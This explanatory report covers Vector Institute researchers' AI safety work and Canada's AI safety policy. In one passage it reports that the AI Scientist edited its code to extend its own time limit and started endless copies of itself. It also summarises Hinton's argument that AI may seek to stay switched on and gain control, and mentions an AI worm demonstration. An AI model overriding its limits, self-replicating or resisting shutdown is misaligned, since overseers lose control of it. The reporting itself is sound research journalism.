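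Grosse's group also works on rare failures. A fault that occurs once in a million answers will occur about a thousand times in a billion. The usual training method lets a model answer, scores the answers and makes low-scoring ones less likely. As bad answers become rare, the model stops producing them in training, so training no longer corrects them directly. Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2025), in *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference*, train a second model to look for bad answers that the first might still give, then make those answers less likely.

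In a toy test, a small model completed the phrase "This man is a" with at most two tokens (words or parts of words), so the team could calculate the exact chance of a swear word. With standard training, the chance fell quickly and then levelled off, but the new method kept reducing it while barely lowering the average score. Each training step takes about twice as much computation, so the team gave the new method half as many updates. A more serious limit is that the second model can search only for outputs that the scoring system rates as bad, so it would miss a plausible lie that earns a high score.

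This newer work is more clearly Vector's than the 2023 study. Wang and colleagues thank Canada's federal research council, the CIFAR chairs programme, Ontario and Vector's sponsors. Zhao and colleagues also received money from the American philanthropies Open Philanthropy and Schmidt Sciences. Grosse has held a CIFAR chair since 2017, but his University of Toronto page lists tracing training data as his focus at Anthropic, so it would be hard to separate his work for the two jobs.

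### Losing influence without a rebellion

In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit, David Duvenaud and four other researchers argue that people could lose control of their societies even if no AI ever tried to seize power. Much other writing about AI risk focuses on such attempts. Duvenaud is a Toronto professor and another of Vector's founders.

"Gradual Disempowerment" starts from the idea that economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they depend on people. Firms need workers and customers, and states need taxpayers and soldiers. If AI can do more of this work more cheaply, a company that insists on human staff will lose business to one that doesn't. Nobody has to plan the replacement, and each step may look sensible. But a government that gets its revenue from automated companies has less reason to care what its citizens want, and workers have no leverage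 from striking if nobody needs their labour.

The losses could then reinforce one another. Companies that no longer depend on workers could use their wealth to shape laws, and those laws could speed up automation. AI systems might also write much of what people read, including arguments that the new arrangement is fine. By the time most people objected, they might be unable to change course. Kulveit and colleagues consider a permanent loss of this kind an existential catastrophe. They argue that the continuation of present trends and incentives would be enough to cause it, without any single breakthrough in AI.

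One objection is that AI systems would prevent this if they really did what their users wanted. A loyal assistant could warn its owner, and citizens could vote for limits while they still had power. The reply is that an assistant can serve one person faithfully without solving a problem of competition. If every company's AI gives it good advice, that advice may be to automate before its rivals do. This reply seems right, but it doesn't show that governments would fail to act. They have restrained profitable industries before, and voters would have years to notice.

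*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) raises a different criticism, that scenarios of this type assume uninterrupted technical progress while people lose their power. This is a real gap in the argument, because mass unemployment might bring political upheaval, which could interrupt the investment that progress depends on. The argument also includes no experiment or probability that anyone could check.

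Others have begun to make this worry more specific. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) presents one version as a flowchart, in which AI displaces workers until they cannot afford to live. This version is narrower than the original worry, because a generous welfare state could feed everyone and still leave them without influence.

Duvenaud is the only one of the six authors who belongs to Vector. He had earlier spent a long sabbatical at Anthropic, working on tests for dangerous behaviour in its models.

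### Deleting a record, and a self-spreading program

Nicolas Papernot, also at Toronto, works on security and privacy, including how to make a model forget data it was trained on. For example, a patient might withdraw consent for the use of a medical record after a hospital has trained a model on it. Deleting the record doesn't remove what the model learned from it, and retraining the model from scratch takes a lot of computation.

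In *Machine Unlearning* (2021), Lucas Bourtoule, Papernot and colleagues proposed splitting the data before training. A hospital, for example, could divide its records into 20 equal parts and train a separate small model on each. The majority vote of the 20 models is the prediction. Each record affects only one model, so deleting a record requires retraining only that model, on one twentieth of the data. The hospital can save more time by training each model on its part in stages and keeping a copy after every stage. To delete a record, it retrains from the last copy made before that record was used.

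The team reported that this made unlearning 4.63 times faster than full retraining on a set of shopping records and 2.45 times faster on photographs of house numbers. The gain shrinks when many people request deletion at once. If 20 patients withdraw and their records are spread at random, the hospital would have to retrain about 13 of its 20 models on average. Each model also learns from less data, which can reduce accuracy, and the loss would be severe for a large language model.

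The method suits personal records better than dangerous knowledge, because information about making a poison may appear in thousands of documents across all 20 parts, and a developer may not know which ones. Papernot and others also showed in 2022 that different datasets can lead to the same parameters, so an outsider can't confirm a deletion by inspecting the finished model, and someone has to audit the training process.

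In June 2026 his laboratory at the university and Vector demonstrated a worm, or self-spreading program, that uses AI. According to the University of Toronto's *U of T researchers demonstrate AI worm could target any online device*, it ran on freely available models, adapting and taking over computing power as it moved from one device to the next. The researchers kept it in an isolated digital laboratory and removed details that could help attackers before publishing.

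Publishing still gives criminals the idea. Papernot's defence is that others are probably developing such programs in secret, and defenders need a head start. This is persuasive as long as the missing details are hard to work out. An experiment in a closed laboratory cannot establish the university's claim that every online device is a potential target. Papernot has been more measured. In *U of T researcher calls for independent testing of powerful AI models*, a University of Toronto interview from September 2026, he says that AI is mostly exposing how weak existing security is. He would rather see investment in basics such as stronger authentication than hope for a sophisticated AI defence.

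In the same interview he calls for independent tests of powerful models before their public release. Companies could in principle use cryptography to prove things about their systems without revealing trade secrets, but he considers this too expensive at present. He proposes that universities test the models in closed environments and publish the results. The proposal is good but has two difficulties. Companies can refuse access unless the law requires them to grant it. Universities also aren't entirely independent of the industry. Google, whose models any such scheme would have to test, helps fund Vector.

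### Tasks as diagrams

Sheila McIlraith's work starts from the difficulty of telling a machine what to do. In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions and receives a numerical reward for good results. It usually has no access to the rule that produces the reward, so it has to learn by trial and error that a task has several steps.

Rodrigo Toro Icarte, McIlraith and colleagues introduced reward machines in 2018 to make those steps explicit. A reward machine is a small diagram of the stages of a task, the events that lead from one stage to the next and the reward for each move. For a robot that must fetch coffee and deliver it to an office, it could look like this:

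| Current stage | Event | Next stage | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fetch coffee | Robot reaches the office | Fetch coffee | 0 |
| Fetch coffee | Robot reaches the coffee machine | Deliver coffee | 0 |
| Deliver coffee | Robot reaches the office | Finished | 1 |

The robot gets no reward for arriving at the office without coffee. The diagram also works as a memory, because the right action in a corridor depends on whether the robot already has the coffee. It speeds up learning too, because when the robot walks into the office empty-handed, the software can also calculate what would have happened at the delivery stage and learn from that. In the team's experiments, this method learned faster than standard methods that couldn't use the diagram.

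People can also read the diagram and correct it before the robot moves. But someone has to write it, and the robot must be able to detect each event reliably. McIlraith's group has since developed ways to learn the diagram from experience, though a learned diagram may contain the mistakes that a written one was supposed to prevent. It also isn't clear what the stages would be for an instruction such as "be a helpful assistant".

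Even a correct diagram leaves things out. The coffee robot might block a corridor with its trolley, since nobody told it not to. In *Be Considerate* (2022), Parand Alizadeh Alamdari, McIlraith and colleagues add other people's prospects to the robot's reward. In simplified form, the robot maximises

a × (its own reward) + b × (the reward others can expect afterwards)

If b is zero, the robot ignores everyone else, but with a larger b it moves the trolley, even if that takes longer. The researchers tested this in simple grid worlds, where they could specify what the others wanted. A real robot would have to guess. Adding up people's interests can also hide a serious harm to one person behind small benefits to many. The paper offers other ways of combining those interests, but choosing among them is an ethical decision that can't be made mathematically.

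McIlraith's funding is largely public. She holds a CIFAR chair, renewed in 2025-26, and has support from the federal research council. She also co-authored the 2025 study with Grosse on tracing training data.

### Whether language models cooperate

Zhijing Jin, who joined Toronto more recently, studies how AI systems interact with one another. A standard test is the public-goods game. Four players have 20 tokens each and can put any number into a common pot, which the organiser multiplies by 1.6 and divides equally. If everyone puts in everything, each ends with 32. If one player keeps all 20 while the others contribute everything, that player ends with 44 and the others with 24. Each player gains by keeping their tokens, but if all four do so, each ends with only the original 20.

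In *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025), David Guzman Piedrahita, Jin and colleagues had copies of a language model play a repeated version of this game. In each round, the copies could join a group that allowed punishments and rewards or one that didn't. Copies had to spend tokens to punish a free-rider, so punishing was itself a contribution to the common good. Some models reached and sustained a high level of cooperation. In others, cooperation fluctuated or gradually declined, and a few models followed a fixed strategy whatever happened. OpenAI's o1 models, which reason at length before answering, cooperated poorly, while some models without this kind of reasoning cooperated well.

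By contrast, in a 2024 study that Jin also worked on, five simulated fishers shared a lake and had to avoid emptying it. Only the most capable models preserved the fish at all, and the best of them succeeded in fewer than 54% of runs. Greater ability seemed to help in that setting, so the two studies together don't support a simple rule that smarter models are more selfish.

The main doubt is whether a game with worthless tokens shows how a model would behave when something is at stake. Keeping the tokens is also the textbook answer for a player who wants the highest score, and a model trained to solve problems may have given it for that reason. Small changes to the instructions might produce a different result, and newer models have replaced those in the study. Jin did the fishing study at the Max Planck Institute in Tübingen and ETH Zurich, and the 2025 team also consisted largely of people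 connected to those institutions, so Vector can claim only part of the credit for this work.

### An automated scientist

Jeff Clune is one of Vector's members in British Columbia. His best-known recent project is the AI Scientist, a system that proposes an idea, searches earlier papers, writes and runs the code for an experiment, and writes a paper on the results. A second part of the system reviews the paper. *Nature* published the research in March 2026.

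Sakana AI, a company in Tokyo, developed the AI Scientist with Clune's group and researchers at Oxford. The Vector Institute credits Clune and his team, and its annual report doesn't mention the company. The institute also calls the system the "first-ever AI scientist". In 2009, however, a British group reported on a laboratory robot that formed hypotheses about yeast genes and tested them itself, although it didn't write papers.

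The first version, from 2024, could produce a paper for about US$15. In 2025 the team submitted three papers written by a later version to a workshop at a leading AI conference, with the organisers' agreement. Reviewers accepted one, which the team then withdrew as planned. Workshops have lower standards than the main conference. Joeran Beel and colleagues independently tested the first version and found that 42% of its experiments failed because of coding errors. Models have become much better at programming since then, so that figure is weak evidence of what such a system could do today.

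In 2024 the developers reported that when an experiment ran past its time limit, the system sometimes edited the code to extend the limit instead of making the experiment faster. In another run it wrote code that kept starting new copies of itself until someone stopped it. The team had put few restrictions on the code, and recommended running such systems in isolation with limited internet access. The team also warned that cheap automated papers could overwhelm human reviewers, and that a system with access to a biology laboratory might make something dangerous before its operators understood what it was doing.

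## Vector's part in Canadian AI policy and the Canadian AI Safety Institute

Vector influences AI policy largely through a few of its members, who advise governments, sign public statements and, in one case, help run a federal research programme. Their statements often go further than any the institute has made.

### Hinton's warnings and Vector's message

Geoffrey Hinton, Vector's chief scientific adviser, left Google in May 2023 to speak freely about the dangers of AI. He warned that people would use it to spread convincing fakes, that it would take away jobs, and that it might become more intelligent than people and escape their control. He has since estimated the chance of AI wiping out humanity at 10% to 20%.

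In September 2026 Hinton briefed US senators. He argues that AI could turn against people even if nobody misuses it, because a system with a goal works out subgoals, and staying switched on and gaining control are useful for almost any goal (Ma, 2026, *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end*). In October he said in a podcast interview that developers should have to prove a powerful model safe before releasing it, as drug companies do with medicines. He thought governments might have only a year or two to prepare, according to Huxiu's *Hinton最新访谈* (2026), a Chinese account of the interview. The same month he joined 400 scientists in calling for a global body to contain AI. *‘We’re creating alien beings’* (Constantin, 2026) describes this call and his reply to Jensen Huang, the head of NVIDIA, who had attacked his predictions. NVIDIA sponsors Vector, so the institute has ties to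 both sides of the dispute.

Hinton's post is advisory, so he cannot commit the institute to his views, and his call for drug-style approval is not Vector policy. But Vector does use his name, and its *AI Policy, regulation, and thought leadership* lists his part in a 2024 meeting in Beijing, where scientists drafted a joint statement on preventing dangerous AI development.

Vector says in its training and economic studies that Canadian businesses should use more AI. This is partly compatible with Hinton's warnings, because his proposals concern the most powerful models, and a retailer that uses a small model to forecast demand adds little to the danger he warns about. Hinton also uses AI in his own research and says that its development will not and should not stop, although TechRadar's *It might be that we would have been better off* quotes him wondering whether people should ever have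 developed it.

In *Canadian AI Safety Institute aims to build community of researchers* (Lowey, 2025), Nicolas Papernot, a Vector member who works on security and privacy, calls safety a prerequisite for adopting AI, and his colleague Catherine Régis says nobody will adopt AI they think is unsafe. This argument holds for faults that customers notice. A hospital will drop a tool that leaks patient records, but the risk that a future model escapes control won't stop a company from buying a current one, and that purchase helps fund the next model.

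The argument also assumes that companies hold back from AI because they distrust it. The federal government agrees, and calls low trust and poor understanding of AI the main constraints on its use. But making AI safer would not persuade firms that see no benefit in using it, and Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Canada’s National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* also cites a survey in which 78% of firms that don't use AI saw no benefit in it for their goods or services.

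### Six principles that bind nobody

The Vector Institute (2023) published six AI Trust and Safety Principles in June 2023, building on earlier work by the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries. In plain words, they are:

1. AI should benefit people and the planet. Vector rejects lethal autonomous weapons, and manipulation that keeps people hooked or coerces them politically.
2. AI should respect democratic values, human rights and the law.
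3. AI should protect people's privacy and security.
4. AI should stay safe and reliable for as long as anyone uses it, which means checking its risks repeatedly.
5. People should get enough information to understand an AI system's results and challenge them.
6. Organisations should answer for the AI they use, and governments need to pass laws.

Vector offered these principles as guidance and a starting point for other organisations' policies. Nobody has to sign them, and there is no inspection or penalty. Vector promised to update its own code of conduct to match. Its policy page still promotes the principles but doesn't mention a revised code. The page also still names Tony Gaffney as chief executive, so the omission may only mean that the page is out of date.

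The ban on autonomous weapons is the most specific commitment, and it may soon matter because the federal government said in its 2026 strategy that its investments in priority industries would favour "dual-use" technology, which has both civilian and military uses. Software that helps a drone navigate through smoke could be used by a rescue team or in a weapon, and the principle includes no rule for deciding whether Vector should work on it.

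### A market for regulators

The Schwartz Reisman Institute for Technology and Society, a University of Toronto centre that studies the social effects of technology, is Vector's main partner on policy. The two advised Ontario on its framework for trustworthy AI in 2021, and researchers from both contributed to a 2024 report on certifying AI systems. Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar and economist, was the institute's first director and has since moved to Johns Hopkins University. In June 2025 she was on leave from Toronto but still belonged to Vector, according to *CIFAR announces first AI safety Catalyst Grants under new national program* (Brooks, 2025).

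Hadfield and Jack Clark, who later co-founded Anthropic, proposed "regulatory markets" as a way for governments to control technology they don't understand well enough to write detailed rules for. The government decides what outcome it wants, such as a maximum rate of serious crashes for self-driving cars. It then licenses several private regulators, and every car company has to hire one. Each regulator chooses its own methods, perhaps inspecting code or monitoring cars on the road, and competes with the others on price and quality. The government checks whether the regulators achieve the outcome and takes away the licence of any that doesn't.

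The main objection is that companies will hire whichever regulator is most lenient. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid credit-rating agencies to judge their products, and the agencies gave high ratings to bad debt. Hadfield and Clark reply that the government must supervise the regulators closely enough to make leniency unprofitable. Suppose a licence is worth $50 million in future profits, and going easy on clients would bring in another $2 million a year. Leniency then pays only if the yearly chance of losing the licence is below 4%.

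For car crashes, the government can count accidents and keep that chance high. The reply is much weaker for the disasters Hinton fears. If a catastrophe is rare, careless and careful regulators will have the same record until one happens, and taking away a licence afterwards would not undo the harm. For those risks the government would have to judge the regulators' methods, which requires the expertise that the scheme was supposed to make unnecessary.

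### The lapsed bill and Vector's lobbying

Canada came closest to a general AI law with the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, which the government introduced in 2022 as part of Bill C-27. It would have required companies to assess and reduce the risks of "high-impact" systems, but it left much of the detail to later regulations. The bill died in January 2025, when Prime Minister Justin Trudeau prorogued Parliament, ending the session.

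Vector lobbied on the act, but the public record doesn't show what position it took. In its 2023 principles, published while the bill was before Parliament, Vector accepted that legislation is necessary but did not endorse this bill. The *Vector Institute* page on Lobbied Canada, an independent site that tracks federal lobbying, counts 50 contacts with the government in a year, the latest in July 2026. It lists four subjects: the act, the use of AI in the federal innovation department, a proposal on health data with research hospitals, and the national computing scheme.

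The earliest contact on the page is dated January 23, 2025, after the bill had died, so most of the contacts were probably about the other three subjects, which concern using AI and paying for it. In 2026 the government promised new laws on privacy and online safety, and neither is on the list. There is little sign here that Vector has pressed the government for stricter rules. Lobbying for computers and data is normal for a research institute, and some of those computers will serve safety research.

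### The Canadian AI Safety Institute

The federal government created the Canadian AI Safety Institute in November 2024 with $50 million over five years. It is an office in the innovation department that coordinates policy and pays others to do research. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Question Period Note* (2025), a briefing for the minister, describes two streams of work. Scientists propose their own projects through a programme at CIFAR, while the National Research Council, a federal research agency, carries out projects that the government chooses. The council had started 13 projects, including work on detecting deepfakes and the risks of AI agents. The safety institute also belongs to an international network of similar bodies, and contributed Cantonese, Farsi and Telugu to the network's joint tests of how models behave in different languages.

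CIFAR's programme has $27 million, more than half of the safety institute's original budget. Papernot directs the programme with Régis, a law professor at the Université de Montréal and a member of Mila. A research council of nine others includes people from all three national AI institutes. Papernot therefore helps decide which Canadian safety research the government pays for, but he doesn't run the safety institute.

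He and Régis initially chose to focus on present and emerging harms, such as deepfakes, privacy violations and discrimination, rather than the possibility that AI might threaten human survival. Hinton's priorities are very different, though the programme's stated aims now include preventing a loss of human control. There is a reasonable case for the choice, since a small programme can produce useful results on deepfakes, and methods for testing whether a model is reliable may also help with larger risks. But Canada's public AI safety programme began with problems that many other researchers were already studying.

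CIFAR has distributed the money slowly. In January 2025 it planned to fund up to six one-year projects (Hemmadi, 2025, *Major report warns that rapid AI advances are upping the tech’s risks*). It chose ten, at $100,000 each, and later added two research networks at $700,000 each, bringing the year's total to $2.4 million. In February 2026 it gave four more projects $165,000 each, and in March it awarded just over $1 million to another eight (Davidson, 2026, *CIFAR awards over $1M to support sociotechnical challenges in AI safety*). These awards total about $4.1 million, or 15% of the budget, after more than a quarter of the five years. Total spending will be higher because the programme also has running costs.

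Even the full $27 million is tiny compared with what companies spend. Lowey notes that Amazon expected to invest about US$25 billion a quarter in 2025, mostly in AI. At that rate, Amazon would spend the programme's whole budget in about two hours.

### What Vector's members are doing with the grants

Vector members lead four of the programme's first 16 projects, with combined funding of $465,000. Three of the four were among the first ten grants. That is about the share one would expect with three national institutes, and there is no sign that Papernot's position helped his colleagues.

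Alán Aspuru-Guzik, a chemist at the University of Toronto, received $100,000 to make automated laboratories safer. In these laboratories, software chooses experiments and robots carry them out, so a bad decision could mix dangerous chemicals while nobody is in the room. In his design, which borrows from aviation, a physical "black box" will record what the laboratory did, several AI agents will watch over the work, and a digital copy of the laboratory will help monitor conditions inside it. The black box can only help explain an accident afterwards, so prevention depends on the other two parts, and the AI agents may make mistakes.

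Sheila McIlraith's $100,000 project extends her work on giving machines explicit descriptions of a task. She wants to turn ordinary documents, such as a staff training manual, into formal rules that people can read and that software can use to check an AI agent. For example, if a manual required a second person's approval for any payment above $10,000, the software could block an agent that tried to pay $12,000 alone. Manuals also contain many instructions like "use good judgement with upset customers", which would be much harder to translate.

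Zhijing Jin, who studies whether language models cooperate, received $165,000 in 2026 to look for mathematical guarantees about groups of AI agents. *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative* (Brooks, 2026) describes a plan to use game theory, the mathematics of decisions that depend on what others do. In principle, one could prove that under certain rules no agent gains by cheating. The proof would hold only for agents that behave as the theory assumes, and in Jin's experiments some models followed a fixed strategy whatever the others did. Her grant is part of the Alignment Project, an international fund led by the UK AI Security Institute. Hadfield received the remaining $100,000 to study whether debates between AI agents can improve their reasoning about social rules.

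CIFAR's announcements describe what these projects will attempt but don't report findings. CIFAR's review of 2025, *A Year of Impact for AI Safety in Canada* (Davidson, 2026), lists Vector's study of 11 language models among the year's funded projects. However, the study isn't one of the ten grants or two networks, and Vector published it two months before CIFAR announced the first grants. CIFAR may have supported it in another way. The review also describes the study's purpose as ensuring that the models are safe in high-stakes settings, but the study could not do this because its tests were mostly about ability.

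### The 2026 strategy

Prime Minister Mark Carney announced a new national strategy, *AI for All*, in June 2026. It includes another $50 million for the Canadian AI Safety Institute to track new risks, pay for research and publish evaluations of models. The government also wants 60% of Canadian businesses to use AI by 2034, up from 12%.

The safety institute's new $50 million is about 2% of the strategy's $2.3 billion. A fund that helps businesses pay for computing gets an extra $700 million (Riehl, 2026, *Canada’s AI strategy contains $2.3 billion in spending*), and a programme to help artists use AI gets the same amount as the safety institute. In 2023 Hinton, Hadfield, McIlraith and Jeff Clune helped write a paper urging companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethics. The comparison is rough because much of the $2.3 billion is not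 for research, but Canada is clearly far below a third.

Vector stands to gain more from the rest of the strategy. *National AI institutes get funding and talent boost from AI strategy* (McLauchlan, 2026) lists about 70 more CIFAR chairs and $130 million for turning research into businesses, which Vector will share with Mila and Amii. Some of the new chairs may study safety, but the commercial money is for start-ups.

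Critics said the strategy was vague about rules. Stan (2026), in *Canada unveils $2.3bn AI strategy with papal nudge on safety*, found few concrete safety measures, no firm dates for new regulation and no clear means of enforcement. The government did promise legislation on privacy and online harm, and a scheme to certify trustworthy AI products. Those measures could help people whose data a company misuses or whose faces appear in fake videos. But Hinton wants governments to be able to stop developers from releasing dangerous models, and these measures would not do that.

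Evan Solomon, the minister for AI, cited the safety institute's new $50 million in September 2026 when asked whether AI threatened human existence. BNN Bloomberg's *Why are we talking about an existential threat from AI?* (2026) reports his answer that the government takes all the risks seriously, but does not give the amount the institute had spent. The same day, Solomon announced that Canada and Germany would invest up to $300 million in LawZero, a Montreal nonprofit founded by Yoshua Bengio to develop a safer kind of AI. LawZero, which has no formal tie to Vector, could therefore receive up to six times the safety institute's new money.

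The government has been bolder abroad than at home. At the United Nations in September, Carney signed a call to control the most advanced models, and in November Canada joined other countries and several AI companies in a declaration on AI safety (Nichols, 2026, *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*). Neither the call nor the declaration gives Canadian officials the power to inspect a model.

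### Whether Canada can test unreleased models

The Canadian AI Safety Institute has no regulatory authority, so it can test an unreleased model only if the developer agrees. It has an agreement with Cohere, a Toronto company, to work together on safety research and testing. It has much less access to the larger American companies.

In February 2026 a shooter killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. OpenAI had earlier banned the shooter from ChatGPT over worrying conversations but had not told the police. After Solomon met OpenAI's chief executive, the company gave the safety institute access to all its "protocols", according to Narcity's *AI safety institute looking at OpenAI protocols*, and Solomon promised a report. These are presumably the company's rules for handling such cases. The institute could use them to judge whether OpenAI should have called the police, but not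 to find out what its next model can do.

In June, the government also gained access to Mythos, a powerful Anthropic model that was not yet available to the public. Boynton (2026), in *Canada has access to Anthropic's powerful Mythos AI model, minister says*, explains that Canada joined a scheme for finding security flaws in software. Officials can use the model to protect computer systems, but the safety institute can't decide whether Anthropic should release the model.

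Other countries have gone further, though their testing is also voluntary. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation has completed more than 40 assessments, including some of unreleased models, under agreements with the main American developers, according to Tom's Hardware. Such agreements are fragile. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the two companies were planning to withhold new models from the UK AI Security Institute. That institute is one of the most experienced testing bodies in the world, so Canada probably can't expect better access through voluntary requests.

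Canada can also work through its allies. In October it renewed its partnership with Britain, and the two governments agreed to share information about advanced models and to explore exchanging staff and coordinating tests, according to the Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026). British testers could teach their Canadian colleagues a lot about testing methods. But if the companies do shut Britain out, the two countries will have fewer new models to test together.
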